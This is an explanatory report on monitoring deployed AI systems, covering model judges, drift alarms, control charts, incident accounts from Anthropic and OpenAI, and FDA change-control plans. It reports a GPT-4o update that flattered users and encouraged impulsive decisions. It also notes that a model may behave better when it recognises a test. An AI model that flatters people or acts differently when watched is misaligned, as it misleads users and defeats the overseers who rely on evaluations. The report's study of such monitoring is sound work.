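
The pharmacist has to check against current advice, not the assistant's pinned edition.

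Smaller drops in accuracy are harder to detect. If accuracy had fallen from 97% to 95%, comparing samples of 400 answers from each month would reveal the change only about three times in ten. Errors about rare drugs are even easier to miss. If one question in 500 concerns the drug with the new limit, there is a 45% chance that the sample contains no such question. The hospital could sample questions about dangerous drugs more heavily and correct for this when calculating the average, but it would also do well to read the regulator's announcements, which are free and name the drug.

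Staff who check a fixed number of cases of each type have to update those numbers when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the claims agent is right on 95% of burst-pipe claims and 70% of theft claims, and the insurer checks 90 of the first and 10 of the second each month because that was once the mix. The measured accuracy is 92.5%. If thefts rise to half of all claims, true accuracy falls to 82.5%, but the monthly check still gives 92.5%. Staff can use a drift statistic on the inputs to see that their sample is out of date.

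Outcomes that become known without anyone labelling them can be misleading as a check on accuracy, because the system may have influenced them. Fosset and colleagues describe a sepsis alert that leads doctors to treat a patient early. The patient recovers, and the record then shows a high-risk warning followed by a good outcome. Scoring the model against such records would count some of its most useful alerts as errors.

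### Model judges as a substitute for labels

A model judge can grade every answer for a small fraction of what the pharmacist costs. Whether its grades can replace the pharmacist's depends on how often the two agree, and the obvious way of measuring that is misleading. With 92% of answers correct, a judge that passed everything would agree with the pharmacist 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

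$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce given how often each party passes an answer. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.92 and kappa is 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. On a popular set of human preferences between two chatbot replies, the judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, to which Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps, can explain only part of this one, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, which the raw percentage leaves out. On a smaller set, where each item had an objectively correct verdict,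 kappa ranged from 0.27 for the weakest judge to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of judge matters a good deal for checking facts.

Judges no longer show much preference for longer answers. In all 21 models, the correlation between extra length and a favourable verdict was below 0.011. Some models still favour a reply because of its position. The order of the replies made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen's verdicts were also extremely consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, so a rerun would not have revealed the bias. If the insurer asks a judge to compare the old agent's letters with the new agent's, it should ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

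A model used as a judge may also disregard the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models questions, reference answers and candidate answers to grade, then replaced the references with wrong ones. The models were supposed to mark a candidate correct if it matched the reference, even when the reference was wrong. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. With more plausible replacements, GPT-4o still lost 22 percentage points and GPT-5 about one.

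When a dose limit changes, the pharmacist's answer key gives the new limit, but the judge model may have learned the old one. Newer models seem to handle this conflict, based on GPT-5, but the hospital can test its own judge with a few invented doses. A judge that receives no key also needs the current advice instead of the pinned guidelines.

The hospital can also use a judge without trusting it. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the sample measures how far the judge is off:

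$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's pass rate on all answers} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the sample}$$

Suppose the judge passes 96% of 10,000 answers. On the 400 that the pharmacist also graded, the judge was too generous on 4.5% and too harsh on 0.5%, so it overstated accuracy by 4 percentage points. Subtracting this error gives an estimate of 92%, with a margin of 2.2 points instead of the 2.7 from the pharmacist's grades alone. Without the judge, the pharmacist would have to grade about 590 answers to get the same margin. A judge that agreed with the pharmacist more often would reduce the human grading needed even further, while a useless one would widen the margin without biasing the estimate.

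### When the judge changes

The correction holds only for the judge that graded the sample. If the provider replaces the judge in July, June's correction no longer applies, and a fall in the pass rate could come from the assistant or the judge.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the effect of upgrades by having successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals, with the analysis plan fixed in advance. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, although many people expect newer judges to be harsher. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, but its scores did little to distinguish them, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Most of that turnover was ordinary noise, since the upgrade added only 14 points to the turnover between two runs of one version.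 The uniform scores are more worrying, though they did not occur when the same model graded computer code, and a reworded prompt partly restored the variation.

The commercial upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had a less dramatic effect. GPT-5.5 graded more strictly and could still tell sound proposals from flawed ones, but the two versions gave opposite pass/fail verdicts on a third of the proposals. Rescaling the new scores cut this to 19%. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on cases with known faults before any switch. They recommend not using the new judge if most scores land on one value, rescoring the old cases or keeping the old judge if the ranking has changed by more than ordinary noise, and rescaling the new scores if they have only moved up or down. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their results, and have since tried them on two pairs of commercial models,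 where the diagnosis seemed right.

Essay marking shows the same unpredictability. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version updates changed how severely the judge marked, and four clearly changed its agreement with human markers. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

Editing the judge's prompt can affect scores as much as replacing the model. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 for the same saved outputs under three versions of the judge. The test used only eight outputs, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. A dashboard that plotted the three scores as one trend would have shown a large improvement, even though the outputs were identical. The paper recommends fixing the version of the judge and its prompt and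 never pooling scores across versions. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, records the judge's identity with every run for the same reason, though this may miss a change if the provider updates the model without renaming it.

The study that recalibrated its judge most often is Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, published in PLOS ONE. For ten weeks, three AI services answered the same 240 prompts and three people rated the answers. One service stayed stable, one improved and one dropped sharply in the middle of the study. A GPT-4 Turbo judge also compared the answers in pairs. Each week Wiese took 30 prompts with human ratings, estimated how strongly the judge favoured the first position, and subtracted that from its verdicts on everything else:

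$$\text{corrected log-odds} = \text{raw log-odds} - \beta$$

If the judge gives the first answer log-odds of 0.8 (a 69% chance of being better) and *β* is 0.5, the corrected log-odds are 0.3 (57%). Agreement with the human raters, measured by the rank correlation Kendall's τ, rose from 0.38–0.52 to 0.59–0.68.

The improvement is useful, but "human-anchored" slightly overstates the role of human ratings in the correction. As Wiese describes the procedure, the judge's preferences determine *β*, and the human ratings are used to measure agreement. If the judge began to favour confident wrong answers, the weekly corrections would not fix the fault, though falling agreement with the human ratings would reveal it. The paper calls the study preregistered but links to no registration, does not name the three services, and dates its judge to a "March 2025 release" of GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI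 introduced well before then. The claim that recalibration helps is plausible, but confirming the exact gain would require repeating the study with a judge that readers can identify.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of old answers that people have already graded, to separate a change in the judge from a change in the system. The current judge regrades these answers at regular intervals. Suppose the judge's pass rate on the insurer's new claim letters falls from 90% to 84%. If its pass rate on 200 anchor letters has also fallen, from 88% to 82%, the judge has become stricter, because those letters haven't changed. If its pass rate on the anchors is still 88%, either the agent is writing worse letters or the claims have become harder.

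Li tested this with real changes of judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the system. Avoiding that error was easy because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm responded only to falling scores. A stricter judging prompt was a harder test, and the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. The method needs enough anchors, however. With 50 instead of 200, regraded a quarter as often, a simulated harsher judge set off the main alarm first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

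Anchors can miss some losses of accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people can fall even when its model and prompt stay the same, because the cases it grades have changed. If the hospital's anchors all concern adults, they can't reveal that the judge grades answers about children's doses badly. Only a fresh random sample from the current month would include those answers.

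The grades on the anchors can also go out of date. When the regulator lowers the dose limit in June, an anchor answer with the old figure still has the "correct" grade that the pharmacist gave it in January. A judge that applies the new limit will rightly fail that answer, but Li's method will treat the disagreement as drift in the judge until someone regrades the anchors.

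## What do monitoring dashboards detect, and what have they missed?

Staff usually see grades from pharmacists and model judges as lines on a dashboard, a screen of charts that software updates while the system runs. Most of the other lines can be computed without labeled data. On an ordinary day, the insurer's dashboard for its claims agent might show these figures.

| Measure | Ordinary day | What could move it |
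|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | 40 seconds | A busy provider, a slow tool |
| Failed requests | 0.5% | An outage, a tool with a new format |
| Cost per claim | 12p | An agent that repeats its own steps |
| Refusals | 8% of claims | A new model, a new safety filter |
| Length of letters | 180 words | Edited instructions |
| Customer ratings | 4.3 out of 5 | Slow service, unwelcome decisions |
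| Decisions graded correct | 90% of a sample | Worse decisions, harder claims, a changed judge |

Dashboards take their speed, error and cost metrics from ordinary software monitoring, and these metrics are reliable for what they measure. If the provider's service fails, the error rate jumps within minutes, and the jump is obvious without statistics. But an AI system can stay available and return valid-looking replies while its answers get worse, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026).

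It also matters whether staff track a figure per day or per request. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), which proposes measures for medical uses, separates the two for cost, time and tokens. The hospital's daily token count may double because nurses are asking more questions, but if the tokens per question double, the assistant's behaviour has probably changed.

Providers publish dashboards too, but these are much coarser. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) reported "degraded performance" in three parts of the company's API, and its first update did not specify whether replies were slow, failing or wrong. The page says its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, so a severe fault in one model for one group of customers might barely change them.

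The evidence that dashboards work is thin. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring, including 37 academic papers; most of the rest were websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report a test on a live system. For generative AI, the review found mostly vendors' claims. None of the sources covers a whole system, from the incoming data through the model and servers to the customer's experience, so staff may see a symptom in one place and be unable to trace where it began.

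### Fifty measures and 180 false alarms

A dashboard with seven measures soon has fifty, once staff split them by type of claim. Suppose software compares each measure with its usual range every day, and the range is wide enough that an unchanged system falls outside it on only 1% of days. The expected number of false alarms in a year is

$$50 \times 365 \times 0.01 \approx 180$$

If the measures are independent, at least one false alarm will occur on about two days in five. If some move together, as cost and length do, the yearly total stays the same but the alarms cluster on fewer days.

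The insurer could widen the ranges until it expected one false alarm a year, which would move the alarm threshold from 2.6 standard deviations from the average to 4.0. A real change that shifted a measure by 3 standard deviations would then trigger an alarm on 15% of days instead of 66%, so staff would hear of it roughly a week late. With the narrower ranges, staff would hear sooner but get so many false alarms that they would learn to ignore them.

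### Small drops and rare failures

The sampled quality score has the opposite problem, because grading is slow and the samples are small. To compare two periods, with accuracy *p*₁ in one and *p*₂ in the other, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, staff need the following number of graded cases in each period:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

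Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% requires 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770, cases per period. At five minutes a case, grading them takes almost 150 hours. Detecting a fall of one point, from 90% to 89%, requires about 14,700 cases per period.

A drop that affects only one kind of request is even harder to see in an average. In one of Li's simulations, answers got worse on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected this, whether a strong judge graded 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of grading, but having more measures requires a stricter alarm threshold for each.

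Rare failures mostly escape sampling altogether. Suppose a large company's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and staff read 200 conversations a day. The chance that a day's sample contains a case is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{200} \approx 2\%$$

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, staff who read 200 randomly chosen conversations a day have an even chance of seeing an example within 35 days and a 95% chance within 150 days. They also have to recognise the advice as dangerous. If the chatbot holds a million conversations a day, 100 people a day receive such advice. If one in twenty of them complains, the company will get about five complaints on the first day.

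Software can search every conversation, so the 2% applies only to failures that nobody has thought to search for. A hospital worried about tenfold dosing errors can have a program check every dose against a table of limits.

### Control charts

Factories dealt with this trade-off long before computers. In the 1920s the engineer Walter Shewhart began plotting measurements from production lines on a control chart, which has a centre line at the normal average and limits three standard deviations on either side. A point outside the limits means somebody should look for a cause.

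Suppose the insurer's staff grade 200 of the agent's decisions every day. At 90% accuracy, 20 are wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so the upper limit lies just below 33. An unchanged agent makes 33 or more errors about once a year. If accuracy falls to 87%, the average rises to 26 and the chart raises an alarm on roughly 9% of days, so staff would wait about 11 days for one.

The chart is slow because it judges each day alone and forgets the others. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses:

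$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 23)$$

Here *x* is the number of errors on day *t*, and 23 is halfway between the normal 20 and the 26 the insurer wants to detect. The total stays near zero while the agent is normal and climbs when it isn't. If the next four days bring 26, 28, 25 and 30 errors, the total goes to 3, 8, 10 and 17. An alarm set at 15 goes off on the fourth day, although no single day reached 33 errors. On average this chart takes about six days to detect the drop, and it raises no more false alarms than Shewhart's.

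*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring language models as the same problem of detecting a change quickly without raising too many false alarms. But the numbers in the chart (20, 23 and 15) come from one system. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied alarm rules from GPT-4o mini to two other models without adjusting them. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule on a different measure raised alarms in 11 of the 18 with Llama and 16 of the 18 with Gemma, but also in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift.

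The insurer therefore has to reset its charts after each new model, using grades from that model. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) addresses the separate problem of choosing a baseline for an agent that is meant to change.

### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

A control chart allows occasional false alarms and controls how often they occur. An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff run it once, on a number of cases they fixed beforehand. If they rerun it whenever a new grade arrives, each run adds another chance of a false alarm.

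Repeatedly checking results against an ordinary statistical bound raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated yes-or-no results whose true rate never changed. They recomputed an ordinary 10% bound as results came in, up to 1,000 of them, and the share of sequences with at least one false alarm quickly passed 10%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, notes that a false alarm is eventually certain if the checking never stops.

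Li measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms when an anchor set is regraded to detect changes in a model judge. Li reran an ordinary test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every regrade, which Li calls the industry's usual practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on the other. In 16 of 60 streams that did contain a change, it raised its alarm before the change happened.

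The alternative works like a series of bets. A test keeps a score that starts at 1, and each new result multiplies the score by a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often staff check it, according to a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

For the insurer, a wrong decision could multiply the score by 1.3 and a right one by 0.967. At the normal error rate of 10%, the average factor is

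$$0.10 \times 1.3 + 0.90 \times 0.967 \approx 1$$

When the error rate is 13%, the score tends to grow, reaching 20 after an average of about 670 graded claims. If each of the fifty measures had a test like this with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the insurer would expect at most 0.5 false alarms over the whole period, compared with 180 a year.

In Li's experiment, a test of this kind raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and detected a slightly more lenient judge in 97% of runs on the first dataset. Li also tried a method related to CUSUM, tuned on 60 unchanged streams. It also raised few false alarms (8%) but detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

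Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a procedure to detect harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. It uses the system's original test to compute an upper bound on its error rate, then computes a lower bound on its live error rate that remains valid however often staff update the bound. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the owner chooses. One version stays valid even if the mix of cases keeps changing.

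The procedure was tried on a small model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Some distortions of the images hardly affected the model and did not trigger the test. Only a slight shift in the digit's position, which people would barely notice, triggered it consistently. The procedure needs labels, possibly delayed, for at least some cases.

It also misses some increases in error, and how large an increase it can miss depends on the size of the original test. In their simulations, 1,000 test cases put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. If the insurer's margin were similar and it chose a tolerance of 2 points, an error rate of 10% would have to rise above 14.5% before an alarm was due. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% would never set off the alarm, no matter how many claims staff graded.

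The test also takes longer to detect a decline that starts later. If the agent in the example above handles 1,000 claims at its normal error rate before it gets worse, the score will typically have sunk to about 0.014. It then needs about 1,600 claims to reach 20, more than twice as many as in the original example. The usual remedy is to start fresh tests as time goes on. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting one at every new result, but a test with a 5% error rate then guarantees only that false alarms are at least 20 results apart on average, so a monitor for daily use needs a test with a far smaller error rate.

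*What Changed?* (2026) found no false alarms with a test of this kind, but the test had about 20% more delay. Its guarantee restarts after each alarm, so a system that runs for years and restarts its monitor often will still get false alarms unless its owner divides the allowed error rate among the restarts. Farran's version, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities still match events, took much longer than its rivals to detect a change that affected only some kinds of input. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses model predictions to supplement scarce labels, much as the hospital can combine a model judge with its pharmacist.

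### Three incidents

These methods show what a monitor could detect, and three published accounts describe what monitoring at two large companies did detect. These are a biased sample, because companies seldom write at length in public about a fault that a dashboard caught within an hour. The accounts are good evidence of how monitoring fails, but almost no evidence of how often it fails.

#### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

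*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is Anthropic's own report of the routing and stray-character faults that Chishti and colleagues cited, and of a third fault that was harder to find.

On 5 August 2025 a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 25 August engineers installed a wrong setting on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude then occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or made obvious errors in code.

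At almost the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip. Claude's probabilities are 16-bit numbers, but the chip converted some of the steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the choice. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August, believing they had fixed the cause, they removed the workaround. This exposed a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear.

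Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. The company says its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Small samples probably explain much of the rest. Suppose that sending a request to the wrong server made a failure 10 points more likely (Anthropic gives no figure). With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 89.92%, and detecting that drop takes about 2.2 million graded cases per period. Customers' own checks would have been no more effective, because an hourly request like those Chauvin and colleagues used to track log probabilities would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

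Some users were affected much more than average because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

Users noticed the problem first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual background of complaints and started an investigation only late in the month. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests, and complaints jumped that day. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Staff did not immediately connect the complaints to the load-balancing change because they had no good way to match reports to recent changes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted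 as feedback.

Anthropic removed the wrong TPU setting on 2 September, eight days after introducing it. It rolled back the token-choosing code on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3, after user reports suggested that Opus 3 was also affected. It fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every cloud platform until 18 September, more than six weeks after the error began.

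The official account of the faults expanded during the investigation. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted one status notice that dated a fault in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 to between 26 August and 5 September, and another that put the trouble with Opus 4.1 at 56.5 hours. A hospital that relied on such notices to decide which answers to recheck would initially have rechecked too few.

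The effect depended heavily on which service the customer used to access the model. Amazon's cloud service misrouted at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests and Google's less than 0.0004%, and neither produced the stray characters. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where routing errors occur.

#### Claude Code, March and April 2026

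Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The model's weights stayed the same, its servers were not at fault, and customers who sent requests to the models directly were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had detected slightly lower quality and much faster replies on most tasks, and the company judged the speed worth the loss in quality. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

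On 26 March it released a change to save money on old sessions. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once if a user had been away for more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. They probably also reached their usage limits sooner, because each deletion forced the servers to process stored text again.

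This bug got past human and automated code review, three kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own daily use of the tool. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. When it later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

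The third change was one line in the system prompt. To make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation that was not in the original tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic deleted the line on 20 April.

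Even the right evaluation can miss a 3-point drop if testers run it only once. Given the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues found on a set of 500 coding tasks, testers need about four full runs of each version to distinguish a drop of that size from chance.

Users had been complaining since early March, but neither the company's own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems they described. Each change affected different people on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* describes the best-known outside evidence, an analysis of thousands of sessions by Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD. She concluded that the model had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, attributed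 the complaints mainly to product choices, including a display that showed less of the model's thinking. He was partly right, since the lower default was one of the causes. But none of the three changes can explain a decline before 4 March, and Anthropic's account does not address it. The reduced display may explain part of the trend Laurenzo found, or something else may have changed.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had earlier answered critics by pointing to its public changelog, which listed two of its changes. The changelog could not have helped anyone with the bug, because the company didn't know about it.

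Anthropic had at least run quality evaluations on two of the three changes before release. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studied successive versions of Qwen Code, another coding agent, and found that none of the project's more than 300 public automated tests measured how many tasks the agent solved or how many tokens and tool calls it used. Versions that did worse on these measures reached users.

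#### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

In the third incident, the model itself changed. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

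OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a trial on a small share of users showed that they liked the new model. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model because the evaluation and trial results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

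The favourable user trial was weak evidence because the company had rewarded the model for pleasing users. Their approval showed that the training had worked, but revealed little about whether the advice was good. The insurer faces the same risk. If its agent paid every claim in full, customer ratings would rise, and a dashboard that treated ratings as a measure of quality would show steady improvement.

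OpenAI's staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they knew something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI reacted much faster than Anthropic did in either of its cases, probably because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people. Anthropic's routing error initially affected fewer than 1% of requests, and its reasoning bug appeared only after an hour's pause.

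OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it did not announce it, and its release notes said little about the changes. It now treats behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. That will presumably delay some harmless updates, since testers will sometimes dislike a model that is fine.

### Which signals worked

User reports helped expose all of these changes, but only after release. Most pre-release tests did not measure what went wrong. Their results can also be misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with customers.

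In the table, "detected" means a signal showed the problem before release, and "detected late" means the signal showed it afterwards. "Missed" means the company checked the signal and saw either no problem or an improvement. The last column gives the number of days from the first release of the change until the company reversed or fixed it, with a range where this took longer for some models or platforms.

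| Kind of change | Tests before release | Speed, cost or ratings | User reports | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Missed | Not reported | Detected late | 30 to 44 |
| Wrong chip setting, stray characters | Missed | Not reported | Detected late | 8 |
| Compiler bug, likely tokens dropped | Missed | Not reported | Detected late | 10 to 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Detected, but accepted | Missed: replies came faster | Detected late | 34 |
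| Reasoning deleted at every turn | Missed | Detected late: usage limits ran out sooner | Detected late | 15 |
| Prompt line limiting length | Missed; broader tests detected it late | Not reported | Detected late | 4 |
| Model update that increased flattery | Missed by evaluations, detected by some expert testers | Missed: trial users liked it | Detected late | 5 |

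## What do regulators ask of locked systems and of systems that change?

Anthropic and OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission for any of the changes behind those three incidents, but medical device makers often need it to change their products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent years working out how to supervise devices whose software changes after approval.

### Why a locked device was easier to approve

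The FDA authorises devices by three routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. A device that resembles one already on sale can take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the two are substantially equivalent. The De Novo route is for lower-risk devices with no such counterpart. On every route, the maker's evidence concerns one version of the device. The maker generally has to apply again before releasing a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

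A locked algorithm suits this system because the device a hospital uses years later is still the one the FDA assessed. An adaptive algorithm learns from the cases it processes, so its output may later differ from the one originally cleared, as the FDA acknowledged in 2019. Barnes & Thornburg's *FDA Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* raises the question of how the agency can find a product safe when it is expected to change afterwards. According to Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019), the FDA had until then authorised only locked algorithms, which manufacturers retested at each update. But it had begun asking applicants to include protocols for changing an algorithm after release.

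### Describing changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker seek permission for future changes at the same time as for the device itself. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and accepted the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice, and the August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts.

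In the description of modifications, the maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go.

In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker sets the pass mark in advance and, if a new version fails, records the failure and does not release that version. It has to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent one, as the insurer should do with its claims agent. It also has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model. If the hospital's staff kept rewording the assistant's instructions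 until it passed all 200 reference questions, the score would overstate how well the assistant answers other questions.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, stays within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original catches 90% and the margin is 2 points. The maker then has to show that every later version catches at least 88%, so small losses across updates cannot add up to more than 2 points.

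The retrained monitor meets its targets, so the maker can release it without a new application. In a variation on the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this without applying again, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

Makers can use a plan to improve accuracy by retraining, accept data from new models of scanner or sensor, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. They can't use a plan to change the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. The FDA's advice is not binding, but makers must follow an authorised plan. A maker that departs from it risks having its device declared adulterated and misbranded, which can lead to seizure or a court order.

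After release, the FDA expects the maker to monitor safety and performance as the changes take effect. The label should tell users that the device has a plan and describe how the current version performs. The agency also asks how the maker will detect a decline in particular groups of patients and whether the maker has criteria for returning to an earlier version. The FDA sets no sample sizes, alarm thresholds or schedule.

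The regulator also does not intend to review changes again when they are made under the maker's plan. The plan's tests therefore need to be able to detect a harmful change, because the maker runs them and judges the results itself.

### Generative AI and performance in use

These plans were developed around models that a maker trains itself for one task. In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request covered ways to detect and correct changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Medical Device Network reported that the FDA had observed that makers mostly test AI devices on past records or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions.

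On 18 August 2026 the FDA followed with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. The comment period closed on 19 October.

The main proposal, which the FDA raises as a question, is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options for that monitoring as repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for a decline in performance. Lenz points out that current quality rules call for new testing when the maker changes the design, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change. She also doubts the FDA will adopt the proposal, because it has offered something similar for other devices and has been reluctant to go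 through with it.

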